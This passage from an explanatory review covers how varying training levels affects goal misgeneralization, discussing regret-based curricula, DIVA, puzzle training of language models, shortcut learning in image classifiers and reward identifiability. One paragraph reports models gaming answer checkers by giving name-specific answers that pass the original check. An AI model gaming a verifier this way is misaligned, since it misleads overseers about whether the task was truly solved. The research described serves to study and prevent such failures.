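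After the agent trains on levels from the collection, ACCEL (adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels) also makes random changes to them, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. It then estimates the agent's regret on the edited levels and keeps those with the highest estimates. Jiang shows that repeated edits can turn very simple levels into complex mazes, because ACCEL keeps the levels the agent has not yet mastered.

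Editing matters when useful levels are rare. In a run of 200 million training steps, ACCEL would draw about 6,100 random batches of 256 levels, or about 1.6 million levels. If α is 0.001 percent, only about 16 of them would be distinguishing. PLR can replay the few it finds, but ACCEL can also edit each one into many variations with different walls and starting positions.

Both methods need an estimate of regret, and the researchers compared two. One is the highest return the agent has achieved on the level minus its current average return. The other uses an algorithm that solves the level exactly, which is possible only because the games are simple. In a cheese maze, for example, the best possible return is 0.999 raised to the power d − 1, where d is the length of the shortest path. In Keys and Chests, the algorithm compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting three keys and opening three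 chests.

### Results with regret-based selection

In most cases, PLR and ACCEL trained agents on a much larger share of distinguishing levels than the generator supplied. In Cheese in the Corner, when 1 percent of generated levels were distinguishing, every version of both methods avoided goal misgeneralization, while domain randomization did not. Some versions also avoided it at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 0.001 percent. PLR with estimated regret was generally less robust than the more advanced versions.

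The extra channels for the dish hardly affected how strongly the methods favored distinguishing levels, probably because regret depends on how much reward an agent misses, not on which cue misled it. This is an important advantage because no one has to specify the proxy goal for the program.

To see where the learned behavior still failed, the researchers tested one agent from each training setup in a single maze, with the cheese in each of 122 positions in turn. Agents trained with better methods and larger values of α could generally find the cheese in more positions, but some still failed at isolated ones. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact positions where an agent failed mean little.

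In another experiment, the cheese was moved in only a few training levels, and only within a square region around the corner. Domain randomization did badly for every region size when the cheese could be anywhere at test time. The regret-based methods still increased the share of levels with moved cheese, and in some cases this was enough for the agent to learn the intended goal.

### When the estimate of regret is wrong

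In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. The researchers attribute this to its estimate of the best possible return on a level, which is the highest return the agent has achieved there so far. That estimate is good only if the agent sometimes plays the level well, which is unlikely to happen by chance on a level with few chests.

In a hypothetical level with ten keys and three chests, an agent spends so long collecting keys that it always opens exactly two chests before time runs out. Its true regret is 1 if we ignore the discount for delay. But its highest and average returns are both 2, so its estimated regret is 0. On an ordinary level with three keys and ten chests, the same agent might open three chests half the time and two the rest. Its estimated regret there is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the program keeps the ordinary level and discards the one that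 could have corrected the agent.

ACCEL's edits probably make this error worse, because they fill its collection with variations of levels it wrongly ranks highly, whereas PLR can only replay levels it has drawn. ACCEL did well in the same game when it used exact regret, which suggests that the regret estimate caused the failure.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, point out that estimating regret from the highest return so far requires at least one good attempt, which is least likely on the hardest levels. Another common estimate, positive value loss, gives high scores to levels where the agent did better than expected, but on a difficult level the agent should more often do worse than expected.

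Their own estimate starts from the critic's prediction V(s) of future reward from a state s. In a deterministic level, the agent could repeat its moves up to any state it visited and then follow its current policy. The best policy must earn at least as much as this, so

regret ≥ max over t of [reward earned before step t + γᵗV(sₜ)] − V(s₀),

where γ is the discount factor and sₜ is the state at step t. If the prediction rises when the agent comes near a key and falls when it wanders away, the agent probably missed an opportunity. The method can detect this even if the agent never achieved the higher return on that level.

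The inequality holds only if V is correct, and a real critic may overestimate returns. The practical version therefore combines estimates over several steps, averages them over the episode, and gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved.

Mead and colleagues tested this in mazes with a key and a locked door. Random generation often put the door where the agent could walk around it, so few of the levels required the key. PLR did very badly with the two common estimates, but with the new one it outperformed the other existing methods they tried. A program that built each maze as the agent explored it did better still, but training took about four times as long.

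They measured success on difficult mazes and did not test for goal misgeneralization. Their estimate might miss it because the estimate relies on the critic. In CoinRun, seeing a coin had no detectable effect on the critic's predictions. If an agent ran past a coin and the critic's predictions did not change, the estimate would not reflect the missed coin.

Other researchers avoid estimating regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability, which favors those that an agent solves some of the time. Learnability is usually calculated as p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it is highest at p = 0.5 and zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails. A level where the mouse never reaches the cheese would therefore score zero, even though it separates the two goals perfectly. Selection by learnability also did poorly in the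 key mazes of Mead and colleagues.

A more direct solution is to train a new policy on each level to find out what return is possible. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such method, but notes that it takes a lot of compute for tasks that take many steps to learn.

### Training without any distinguishing levels

When α is exactly 0, PLR never finds a distinguishing level to replay. ACCEL could not create one in the main experiments because the researchers allowed only edits that kept the level's type the same, so an edit could move a wall but not the cheese. The agents kept pursuing the proxy, as Theorem 1 allows.

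Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tried other kinds of edits. In one version, the last edit could change the type of level, but produced a distinguishing level only with probability α. This version did worse than the original ACCEL because editing a rare distinguishing level usually turned it back into an ordinary one. In another version, the last edit placed the cheese at random, or randomly made either keys or chests scarce, regardless of α. These edits let the program fill its collection with distinguishing levels even when α was 0, and training could prevent goal misgeneralization.

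The variation in the cheese's position came from an edit that the researchers had written into the editing program, not from the level generator. The program then used regret to keep the levels where the change mattered. If the program could have edited only walls, the cheese would have stayed in the corner however long the search continued, so this result does not show that regret can reveal a feature that nobody varied.

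### Access to the levels and a correct reward

One of the two assumptions the researchers state is that the agent can train on distinguishing levels once the program has identified them. They think this is reasonable when a simulator, or a learned model that generates environments, can produce a very wide range of situations. They suggest that if no distinguishing level is available before deployment, other methods may be necessary, such as having the agent recognize unfamiliar situations and ask an expert.

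The other assumption is that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels. This may fail because designers usually check their reward functions on common situations. Suppose a programmer knows the cheese is always in the corner and writes code that rewards the mouse for reaching the corner. This code would still reward the corner on a level where the cheese is somewhere else. A mouse that went to the cheese on that level would have high regret. The program would therefore select more such levels and train the mouse to ignore the cheese.

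The experiments met both assumptions by design. The games could place the cheese anywhere, and their code always rewarded reaching it. The researchers suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain on rare levels and encourage safe behavior there.

### Random parameters that produce little variety

A simulator can also have many adjustable parameters and still produce very similar levels. *Enabling Adaptive Agent Training in Open-Ended Simulators by Targeting Diversity* (Costales and Nikolaidis, 2024) studies this problem with agents that get several attempts at each level and can learn from earlier ones.

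In their simplest game, an agent searches a grid for a hidden goal. The goal's vertical position depends on the sum of 24 numbers, each of which is −1, 0 or 1. The sum can range from −24 to 24, but if the three values are equally likely, it falls between −8 and 8 more than 95 percent of the time. The goal is therefore nearly always close to the middle row, even though all 24 numbers vary independently. Changing one number moves the goal very little, so ACCEL's small edits make slow progress too.

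The researchers made a racing game difficult in a similar way, by shrinking the region of parameter values that produced varied tracks to one thirty-second of its usual size, so that most random tracks had few bends. PLR and ACCEL did not recover the missing variety in these games, even with about three times as many simulator interactions as the researchers' own method.

That method, DIVA, searches for variety directly:

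1. People choose measurable features of a level, such as the total amount of turning in a track, and supply sample values from the kind of levels on which the agent will have to perform. The standard number is 100 samples per feature.
2. The program divides the range of feature values into cells, then repeatedly alters levels and stores those that fill new cells. It can measure most features without having an agent play the level, which makes the search much cheaper.
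3. The agent trains on the stored levels, drawn in proportions that match the samples.

DIVA's agents clearly outperformed those trained with domain randomization, PLR or ACCEL. On 20 tracks modeled on real Formula 1 circuits, they even did better than agents trained on the varied tracks the samples came from. Costales and Nikolaidis think this may be because DIVA's tracks had fewer but sharper turns.

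The researchers built the awkward parameters themselves because published simulators usually have carefully designed ones, so the results do not show how common the problem is. Still, they show that counting random parameters is a poor way to measure how varied training is.

Selecting levels by regret may be useful once the levels are varied. When the researchers gave DIVA a slightly wrong description of the target tracks, using PLR to select from the stored levels brought results back to about what they were with the right description. With the right description, adding PLR made no significant difference.

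DIVA depends on people to name the features that matter. It needed only measurements of levels from the target setting, not the complete levels. But a designer who used it for CoinRun would have to think of measuring the coin's position, and would need samples in which the coin was not always at the far right.

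## Language models trained on generated rule puzzles

Researchers also use procedural generation to train language models. One program creates a puzzle, the model answers in text, and another program checks the answer and sets the reward. *REASONING GYM* (2025) is one of several text-only collections of such programs, and *TRON* (2026) extends the method to images with 520 puzzle generators. A language model has already learned from a huge amount of text when this training starts, so its inductive bias differs from that of a maze agent that starts with random weights.

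*WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training on generated puzzles helps a model work out rules it did not see in training. Six of the nine authors work at Fleet AI, which creates simulated worlds for AI systems and so has a commercial interest in showing that such training works.

### Path puzzles with hidden rules

The puzzles resemble those in the video game *The Witness*. The model sees a grid made of text characters and must draw a path from a start cell to a goal cell. Each game has hidden rules about which paths are valid. If a submitted path breaks a rule, the game rejects it and highlights the cells at fault. The model can write notes about the rules and reread them until the game ends.

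There are 22 training games. Eight each use one rule from *The Witness*, and the other 14 use new rules produced by the generator. Another eight games are for validation: four combine rules from training in new ways, and four use kinds of rules that don't appear in training. The final test uses 17 private games of 20 levels each, also with new rules. Ning and colleagues ran 18 existing models on the private games, and the best, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved only 24 percent of the levels.

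### How the generator chooses levels

The generator starts from a description of a rule in ordinary language. It writes two separate programs that check the rule, and rejects the rule if the programs keep disagreeing. It then creates many candidate levels and keeps one only if:

- the shortest solution takes at least five actions
- more paths would count as solutions without the rule
- simple strategies that ignore the rule fail, and random play succeeds at most 0.4 percent of the time

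Automatic filters like these removed 97 percent of the candidates and left 760 levels.

The generator also uses a list of wrong rules that a player might believe. For each wrong rule, at least one level must have a stored solution that breaks it. The game accepts that solution, so a player who submits it learns that the rule is wrong. If no available level refutes a wrong rule, the generator creates more levels.

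In an invented example, a path runs from the bottom left to the top right of a three-by-three grid, and the hidden rule is that it must pass through a star. The two wrong rules on the list are that the path must pass through the center and that the first move must be to the right.

| Level | Position of the star | Stored solution | "Pass through the center" | "Move right first" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
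| 1 | Center | Right, up, up, right | Fits | Fits |
| 2 | Bottom right | Right, right, up, up | Refuted | Fits |
| 3 | Middle of the left side | Up, right, right, up | Fits | Refuted |

Level 1 alone is consistent with all three rules, but the three stored solutions together are consistent only with the star rule. A player may still miss this evidence by taking a different route. In level 3, for example, the detour right, up, left, up, right, right also reaches the star, and it fits the belief that the first move must be to the right.

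Stored solutions also cannot show that a rule is too lenient. If a player wrongly believes that any path is valid, every stored solution fits that belief, and only a rejected path can correct it.

### What the levels settle

These levels can give a player enough evidence to work out the rule within one episode, much as OpenAI's robot hand inferred the physics of its current simulation. Training instead adjusts the model over many episodes, and different ways of playing can earn the same reward. One model might learn to test its guesses against the evidence, while another might memorize the rules of the 22 training games, whose levels never change. Both could solve every training level, so researchers need games with unfamiliar rules to tell the models apart, just as a player needs distinguishing levels to tell possible rules apart.

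Some features are also the same in every game. The model has to find out which way each numbered action moves, but action 1 always means up, action 2 down, action 3 left and action 4 right. Training therefore never penalizes a model that assumes these meanings without checking. Ning and colleagues did not test the trained model on games that assign the numbers differently.

### Results of the training

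Ning and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B for 30 rounds. They turned off its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. In each round, the model played every training game eight times. It earned 1 point for each level solved and 0.5 for finishing all ten training levels of a game, and lost 0.005 each time the program asked it for a response.

Their main score covers the first five levels of each game and compares the model with human players. A solved level earns

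(actions people needed / actions the model needed)²,

up to a limit of 1.15. Level 5 counts five times as much as level 1, and the total is scaled to 100. A model that solved only the first level of every game, as efficiently as people did, would score 100 × 1/15, or about 6.7.

On the private games, still with thinking off, training raised the score from 2.1 to 5.4 and the number of levels solved from 67 to 122 out of 1,700. The trained model was still a weak player, but memorizing the training rules would not explain its improvement, because the private games used rules that were not in its training.

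Scores on the validation games rose both for new combinations of trained rules and for new kinds of rule. Scores on the new kinds started near zero and ended at about the same level as scores on the combinations. Ning and colleagues used validation scores to choose which version of the model to keep, so the private games are the fairer test.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the model the true rules of the validation games in writing before it played. This hardly helped the untrained model, which scored 10.1 with the rules and 8.0 without them. After ten rounds of training, the model scored 47.7 with the rules and 15.9 without them. Much of the improvement may therefore be in applying a known rule, a skill that is useful whatever the rule is. The training reward does not separate this skill from discovering rules, since solving a level requires both.

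The researchers also used four outside benchmarks to test how well the model, with thinking on, could find rules and test guesses. After 20 rounds, it had gained 4.8 points at decoding invented ciphers, 3.4 at discovering physical laws in simulated experiments, 2.3 at eliminating wrong rules with its first five tests, and 6.1 at choosing tests that could disprove its own guess. The average gain was 4.1 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.1 to 6.2, but only the intervals for ciphers and for eliminating wrong rules excluded zero. These tasks have no grid or path, so some of what the model learned helped on tasks without the features that all the games share. The researchers did not compare the model with one trained on other generated tasks, which might have made the same gains.

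The same training improved neither the training reward nor the validation score of Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. Ning and colleagues attribute this to the model's size, though it also belongs to an older version of the Qwen family. It may have solved too few levels to learn from, like the Procgen agents that trained on a single difficult level and scored zero.

### Layout variety and rule variety

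In an appendix, Ning and colleagues ask whether training needs more layouts for each rule. They took four training games that had a second, unseen set of levels with the same rules but different boards, and tested the model on both sets. The table shows the average number of levels the model completed on the trained set, then on the unseen set.

| Game | Before training | After 10 rounds | After 30 rounds |
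|---|---|---|---|
| ft10 | 1.19 / 0.75 | 6.44 / 5.94 | 3.75 / 5.00 |
| ft14 | 2.25 / 1.31 | 3.12 / 2.88 | 3.44 / 2.12 |
| ft15 | 2.81 / 2.12 | 2.50 / 2.62 | 1.88 / 2.31 |
| ft16 | 2.06 / 3.69 | 4.31 / 4.62 | 2.44 / 3.25 |

The improvement carried over to the unseen boards. After ten rounds, the model's average over the four games had risen from 2.1 to 4.1 levels on the trained sets and from 2.0 to 4.0 on the unseen ones. But one game, ft10, accounts for almost two-thirds of the gain on unseen boards after ten rounds and nearly 90 percent after 30.

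It is also unclear how different the two sets are. The appendix table lists "Δslots" for each game without defining the term, and the entry for ft10 is 4–5. If these are the positions at which the sets differ, the model had trained on most of the levels in the unseen set for ft10.

Ning and colleagues' data do not support their conclusion that "level diversity is not necessary and we can focus on rule diversity." The data show that the model had not merely memorized its boards, at least in these games, but the researchers did not test whether training on more layouts would improve it. They also did not vary the number of rules, so the experiment contains no evidence that more rules would help. A proper comparison would train one model with more layouts per rule and another with more rules, for the same number of episodes.

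The model also had little time to memorize the games, since it played each one only 240 times over 30 rounds. The CoinRun agents that overfitted small sets of levels played each level far more often. Longer training on the same boards could cause the model to overfit too.

### Action names that never changed

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested a kind of fixed feature that the WITNESS experiments did not test. They trained language models on Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets. Every training puzzle had one box on a 6 by 6 grid, and the instructions always called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". In the tests, the instructions renamed the moves, for example to "1", "2", "3" and "4".

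Most of the models learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Some examples gave only the correct move, while others included step-by-step reasoning. In some versions, the researchers replaced the four names with random words in each example and stated what the words meant. The table shows success rates for a Qwen model.

| Training | Usual names | Three sets of new names | New names in the instructions, only old ones accepted | 10 by 10 grid, two boxes |
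|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only, fixed names | 98% | 0% | 93% | 19% |
| Moves only, random names | 91% | 84–92% | 0% | 9% |
| With reasoning, fixed names | 100% | 22–80% | 3% | 28% |
| With reasoning, random names | 100% | 97–100% | 0% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed names | 90% | 55–76% | 0% | 10% |

The model in the first row solved none of the renamed puzzles, but it succeeded 93 percent of the time when the game accepted only the old names, contrary to the instructions. It had learned to ignore the instructions because they had never changed in training. Training on thousands of different board positions did not prevent this, but using random names did. On the larger board with two boxes, random names helped only when the training examples included reasoning.

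The names were also fixed in the third and fifth rows, yet those models often followed the new instructions. Pretraining may explain this. Early in fine-tuning on moves alone, models still used the new names when told to, but lost this ability as training continued. Reinforcement learning, which here began with brief training on examples with reasoning, seems to have preserved more of it. For each row, the researchers reported the version of the model with the best average across the tests, so all the figures are somewhat favorable.

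Their study responds to *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which used a card game where the model combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings always counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised success under the new values from 11.5 to 15.0 percent, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4 percent.

In the same game, Lin and colleagues varied the value of the face cards during fine-tuning on answers alone. A Llama model's success rose from 0 to 64 percent when the cards counted as 5, but reached only 10 percent when they counted as 12, probably because this also required arithmetic with larger numbers than it had practiced. Fine-tuning on examples with reasoning gave 83 percent when the cards counted as 12, even though they had always counted as 10 in training.

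Fixed names can also let wrong answers past the program that checks them. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes models that are asked for a general rule but give an answer tied to the names of particular objects. The answer passes the original check but fails on the same puzzle with the objects renamed. Checking answers on the renamed puzzle during training removes the incentive for this shortcut.

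### Functions that never changed the length

In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) found that training can improve how a model handles a feature even if that feature never varies in training. They used reinforcement learning to teach a 7-billion-parameter model to run functions backward. Given a function's code and an output of 4 to 6 digits, the model must find two inputs that produce that output. In training, the input and output always had the same length.

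The model succeeded about 91 percent of the time on new functions of this kind but only 6 percent on functions that add or remove a digit. It usually worked backward through the code on the familiar kind, but did so in only 48 percent of its answers on the length-changing functions. In the rest, it guessed whole strings of digits, often until it reached the answer length limit. This is a capability failure, because the model was still searching for the right inputs.

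Pang and Wang then trained another model on an equal mixture of the original functions and functions with exactly one correct input for each output. Like the original functions, the added ones kept the output the same length as the input. Yet the new model worked backward in 91 percent of its answers on length-changing functions, and it was substantially more accurate than the earlier model.

They explain this by how often guessing earns a reward. If only one five-digit input is correct, a random guess has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right, so working backward has a much larger advantage than when many inputs are correct. Further experiments led them to reject greater variety or difficulty as the main reason for the improvement. The added tasks seem to have made the model prefer working backward, which also worked when the length changed. Raising the share of these tasks to three-quarters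 made working backward even more common but reduced accuracy, partly because the model had less practice at finding several answers.

However, the test changed more than the length, so the 6 percent does not measure the effect of length alone. One sample problem requires finding three inputs that produce a nine-digit output.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports a benefit from a method closer to domain randomization. Adding small amounts of irrelevant text to what language-model agents observed during training consistently improved their performance in domains they had not trained on.

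## What added variation rules out and what it leaves open

The language-model experiments give some support to both views of varied training. Training on new Sokoban boards did not teach a model to follow renamed moves, but Pang and Wang's extra functions helped with changes in length not seen in training. Part of the disagreement is mathematical. If some policy is optimal on every level, adding levels cannot create a new tie for the best policy.

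### Why more levels cannot create a new tie

Let Opt(θ) be the set of policies that earn the best possible return on level θ. The policies that are optimal on every level in a collection L are those that all these sets have in common:

S(L) = ∩ Opt(θ), taken over every θ in L.

If a designer adds more levels, M, a policy has to be optimal on both the old levels and the new ones to stay in the set:

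S(L ∪ M) = S(L) ∩ S(M).

Every policy in the new set was already in S(L). As long as the new set is not empty, its members are exactly the policies with the highest average return, because a policy that falls short on any level that has positive probability has a lower average. Policies that tie for best after the addition therefore also tied for best before it.

However, the set may not shrink at all, because a new level removes a policy only if the policy falls short on that level. In the introductory example, a million more rooms with a yellow key would not remove the policy that goes to yellow things.

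The argument fails if no policy is optimal on every level. Adding slippery floors made 1 m/s the best speed for the robot that could not tell them from rough ones, although that speed had not been optimal before. The reward must also be correct on the added levels, or they may rule out the intended policy.

Real training also does not reach the exact optimum, and it produces a single policy rather than a set. More variation can therefore still leave an agent with a wrong goal, or even give it a new one.

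### A different choice among the remaining policies

Added levels can change the inductive bias that determines which of the remaining policies a network learns. Suppose a network trained in a plain room recognizes the yellow key by its shape. Busy wallpaper might make the shape harder to see than the color, so that the network learns to go to yellow things instead. Both policies are optimal with or without the wallpaper. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's textured backgrounds seem to have shifted their agents' reliance between color channels in this way.

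In *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary*, Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020) describe two second-hand books of chess puzzles. In one, a previous owner has drawn red arrows that show the solutions, and in the other, someone has written the solutions by hand. A student who learns only to follow the arrows fails on the second book, but one who follows either arrows or handwriting solves every puzzle in both without learning chess. This combined strategy would also have worked with the first book alone, so adding the second book did not create it but did rule out the simpler shortcut of following only arrows.

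Parascandolo and colleagues argue that ordinary training favors such combinations because it averages the weight changes computed from different examples and stops once the error is low. Their method changes a weight only if most of the training environments would move it in the same direction. In a test with networks learning CoinRun by imitation, this improved performance on new levels.

### Dilution

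Suppose 2 of 100 equally likely training levels are distinguishing. A proxy policy loses the whole reward of 1 on each of those two and nothing on the others. Training accepts any policy whose average return is within 0.01 of the best. The designer then adds 900 levels, none of them distinguishing.

| | 100 levels | 1,000 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishing levels | 2 | 2 |
| Average loss of the proxy policy | 0.02 | 0.002 |
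| Within the tolerance of 0.01? | No | Yes |
| Largest loss on any level | 1 | 1 |

The proxy policy becomes acceptable once there are 200 levels, since 2/200 = 0.01. Theorem 1 in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes this situation. The proxy policy is still not optimal, so the shrinking-set argument holds, but the set of policies that are good enough has grown. The agent also gets less practice on distinguishing levels. In 100,000 episodes, it would meet one about 2,000 times with the smaller set and 200 times with the larger one.

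Dilution depends on which levels the designer adds. If 18 of the 900 new levels were distinguishing, both the share of distinguishing levels and the average loss would stay at 2 percent. A designer who judged policies by their largest loss would also avoid the problem, because adding levels can raise that loss but never lower it.

### Wider competence

Training on more levels can also improve an agent's skills without correcting its goal, so that it pursues the wrong goal more successfully. When interpretability researchers trained networks to play CoinRun, those trained on 100 levels completed 63 percent of new levels, and those trained on 100,000 completed 99 percent. Suppose both always ran to the right, the coin lay off their route in half of all new levels, and its position did not affect their chance of reaching the end. By this rough calculation, they would reach the end without the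 coin in about 32 and 50 percent of new levels.

This makes the outcome worse only if pursuing the wrong goal does harm, as it did for the agent that followed a partner to the wrong spheres.

### Suppressing one of two shortcuts

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested whether suppressing one misleading cue makes an image classifier rely more on another. They built a dataset, UrbanCars, in which each image shows a car in front of a background with another object on the right. The classifier has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks.

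In 95 percent of the training images, the background matches the type of car. The other object in the image, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matches the type of car in 95 percent, independently of the background. Both cues therefore match in 90.25 percent of images, and neither does in 0.25 percent. In the test images, neither cue is related to the type of car.

Li and colleagues report that an ordinary classifier got 97.6 percent right on the usual mix of images. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was misleading, 11.2 points lower when only the object was, and 69.2 points lower when both were.

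They then tried four methods that use cue labels to stop a classifier from relying on the cues. The table shows the gaps in percentage points. Ordinary training used the labels only to choose which version of the classifier to keep.

| Method | Object gap, with background labels only | Background gap, with object labels only | Background and object gaps, with both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.3 | 15.4 | 15.3 and 11.2 |
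| gDRO | 26.9 | 31.4 | 10.9 and 3.6 |
| DI | 27.0 | 36.1 | 2.2 and 1.0 |
| SUBG | 36.4 | 60.2 | 4.7 and 0.3 |
| DFR | 13.6 | 19.1 | 10.7 and 6.9 |

With labels for only one cue, every method reduced that cue's gap and increased the other's. With labels for both cues, every method reduced both gaps, but accuracy on the usual mix fell to between 71.1 and 91.6 percent.

SUBG is the closest of the four to randomizing a cue, because it discards images until the cue no longer predicts the type of car. Balancing one cue removes 90 percent of the images and balancing both removes 99 percent, so some of SUBG's errors may come from having little data left.

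In all eight tests with labels for one cue, the gap shrank for images where both cues mislead. With background labels, for example, DI reduced it from 68.5 to 25.2 points. Suppressing one cue helped with the hardest images but made errors more common on some easier ones.

Other methods infer the labels from a classifier early in its training. On UrbanCars, the classifier's predictions matched the background in 82.6 percent of images after one pass through the data and the object in 60.6 percent. After two passes, both figures were about 71 percent. EIIL, one of these methods, suppressed different cues depending on how long the classifier had trained. With the classifier from the first pass, it left a background gap of 4.2 points and an object gap of 24.7. With the classifier from the second, the gaps were 21.5 and 6.8.

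Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they put a similar watermark on every test photograph, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.1 to 49.4 percent overall but rose by 40 points on cartons.

In a separate comparison, retraining only the network's last layer on images repainted in other styles made the network less dependent on texture but raised the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points. This increase is much weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class and 6 points represent just three images.

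Adding the watermark still raised CLIP's score on cartons by 12 to 16 points, even though CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions to billions of captioned images. At least some of those training sets also show cartons with watermarks, so the extra images repeated the association between the two.

The researchers' method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image, and another layer estimates how much weight to give each of these layers. On UrbanCars, it reduced the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with 96.7 percent accuracy on the usual mix. People have to specify the kinds of shortcut in advance.

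### Why the other gap grows

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known shortcuts can lead models to exploit unknown ones, and that tests for the known shortcuts would not reveal this. *MiMu* (2025) proposes another method for handling several shortcuts at once and describes the effect of their interaction as unknown.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) offers an explanation based on a simplified linear classifier. The intended feature and each shortcut raise the correct answer's score when they point to that answer and lower the score when they mislead. The classifier is right if the total is above zero. Randomizing a shortcut in training reduces its contribution to zero.

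In an invented example, the car contributes 2, the background 3 and the object 2.5. The totals are:

| Misleading cue | Nothing randomized | Background randomized | Both randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Background | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Object | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Both | −3.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

Randomizing the background makes the classifier fail when only the object is misleading, because the background no longer compensates for the object's contribution, which is still 2.5. A larger gap therefore does not prove that the classifier gives the object more weight, though a deep network might also weight it more. The worst case, which is the lowest total in each column, improves from −3.5 to −0.5 and then to 2.

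In this model, a classifier labels every group of images correctly when the intended feature contributes more than all the remaining shortcuts together. In logistic regression, a cue that matches the label with probability p contributes log(p/(1 − p)). Two shortcuts that each match 95 percent of the time contribute 2.94 each, so the intended feature must match more than 99.7 percent of the time to outweigh them. If one of the shortcuts is randomized, the intended feature only has to match more than 95 percent of the time. Varying every shortcut is therefore not always necessary.

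Alavi tested this on a network classifying images of cats and dogs that contained four artificial shortcuts, such as a colored border, each matching the label 95 percent of the time. With no shortcut randomized, accuracy was 99.2 percent on ordinary test images and 0 percent on the worst-performing group. With all four randomized, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 70.9 percent. Randomizing one more shortcut lowered accuracy by an average of 32.7 percentage points in groups where that shortcut had been helpful and another was still misleading.

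Another test had eight shortcuts, and training randomized four of them. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only the other shortcuts were misleading, and none of the 15 groups of such images improved significantly. This is direct evidence against the idea that varying some features makes a network depend less on the rest. But the test was hard, because the intended feature alone supported only about 73 percent accuracy and the shortcuts were easy to see. In the robot experiments by Jin and colleagues, varying the table's height did help in scenes with distractors, probably because it corrected a different error.

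Alavi also tested faulty variation, using bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. With only the background randomized, accuracy on the worst group was 93.4 percent. Accuracy fell to 63.4 percent when 5 percent of the altered training images showed the wrong kind of bird but kept the old label. The work is a preprint, and Alavi discloses that AI tools helped develop the theory, draft the proofs and run the experiments.

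### Choosing environments to identify a reward

Researchers can also use varied environments to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. Amin and Singh (2016) study this in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the agent acts optimally, that the observer knows how each environment works, and that the reward depends only on the agent's state.

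For each environment E and the behavior π that the observer sees there, K(E, π) is the set of reward functions that would explain the behavior. After several environments, the possible rewards are those in all of these sets, which is the shrinking-set argument applied to rewards instead of policies.

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity:

- **Representational:** some reward functions lead to the same behavior in every environment. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant changes nothing, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A reward that is the same in every state is also consistent with any behavior. No experiment can remove this ambiguity.
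- **Experimental:** two rewards explain the behavior seen so far but would lead to different behavior elsewhere. For example, an agent that walks to x by way of y may value both places or only x. Moving the walls can show which.

If the observer can make any action lead to any state, they can quickly remove the experimental ambiguity. The observer first offers the agent choices between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. For each other state, the observer then offers a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best one otherwise. The value of α at which the agent is indifferent shows how much it values that state.

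Each experiment tests many states at once and halves the remaining uncertainty, so the number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.001, about 24 environments would be enough (7 to find the best state, 7 for the worst and 10 for the gambles).

An observer who can only build walls has less power. Amin and Singh simulated this in 10 by 10 grids with one state worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. With a single maze, the best estimate of the rewards had an error above 5. After 25 mazes, the error was 0.97 with the better of two random methods and 0.27 when a program chose each maze to rule out as many rewards as possible. The program chose among mazes from one of the same random generators, so the improvement came from selection.

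The random methods also seemed to stop improving, perhaps because typical mazes provided no further information. Any ambiguity that remains after an observer has tried every available environment is permanent.

Even the observer with unlimited control works with a fixed list of states. If every key on that list is yellow, the observer cannot learn whether the agent values keys or yellow things by changing where the actions lead, unless someone adds a state with a blue key. The assumption that the agent acts optimally for one reward is also doubtful for trained networks, such as the one that sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

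### Separating varied from unvaried factors

Training can also compare two versions of the same image and learn what they have in common. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, describe what this can recover. They divide the factors behind an image into content c, which stays the same when someone alters the image, and style s, which may change. A function f produces the image from both:

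original image = f(c, s), altered image = f(c, s′).

A network learns to give both versions of an image the same internal description, while a further condition keeps it from giving every image the same one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the best description contains all of the content and none of the style. The proof holds even when content influences style.

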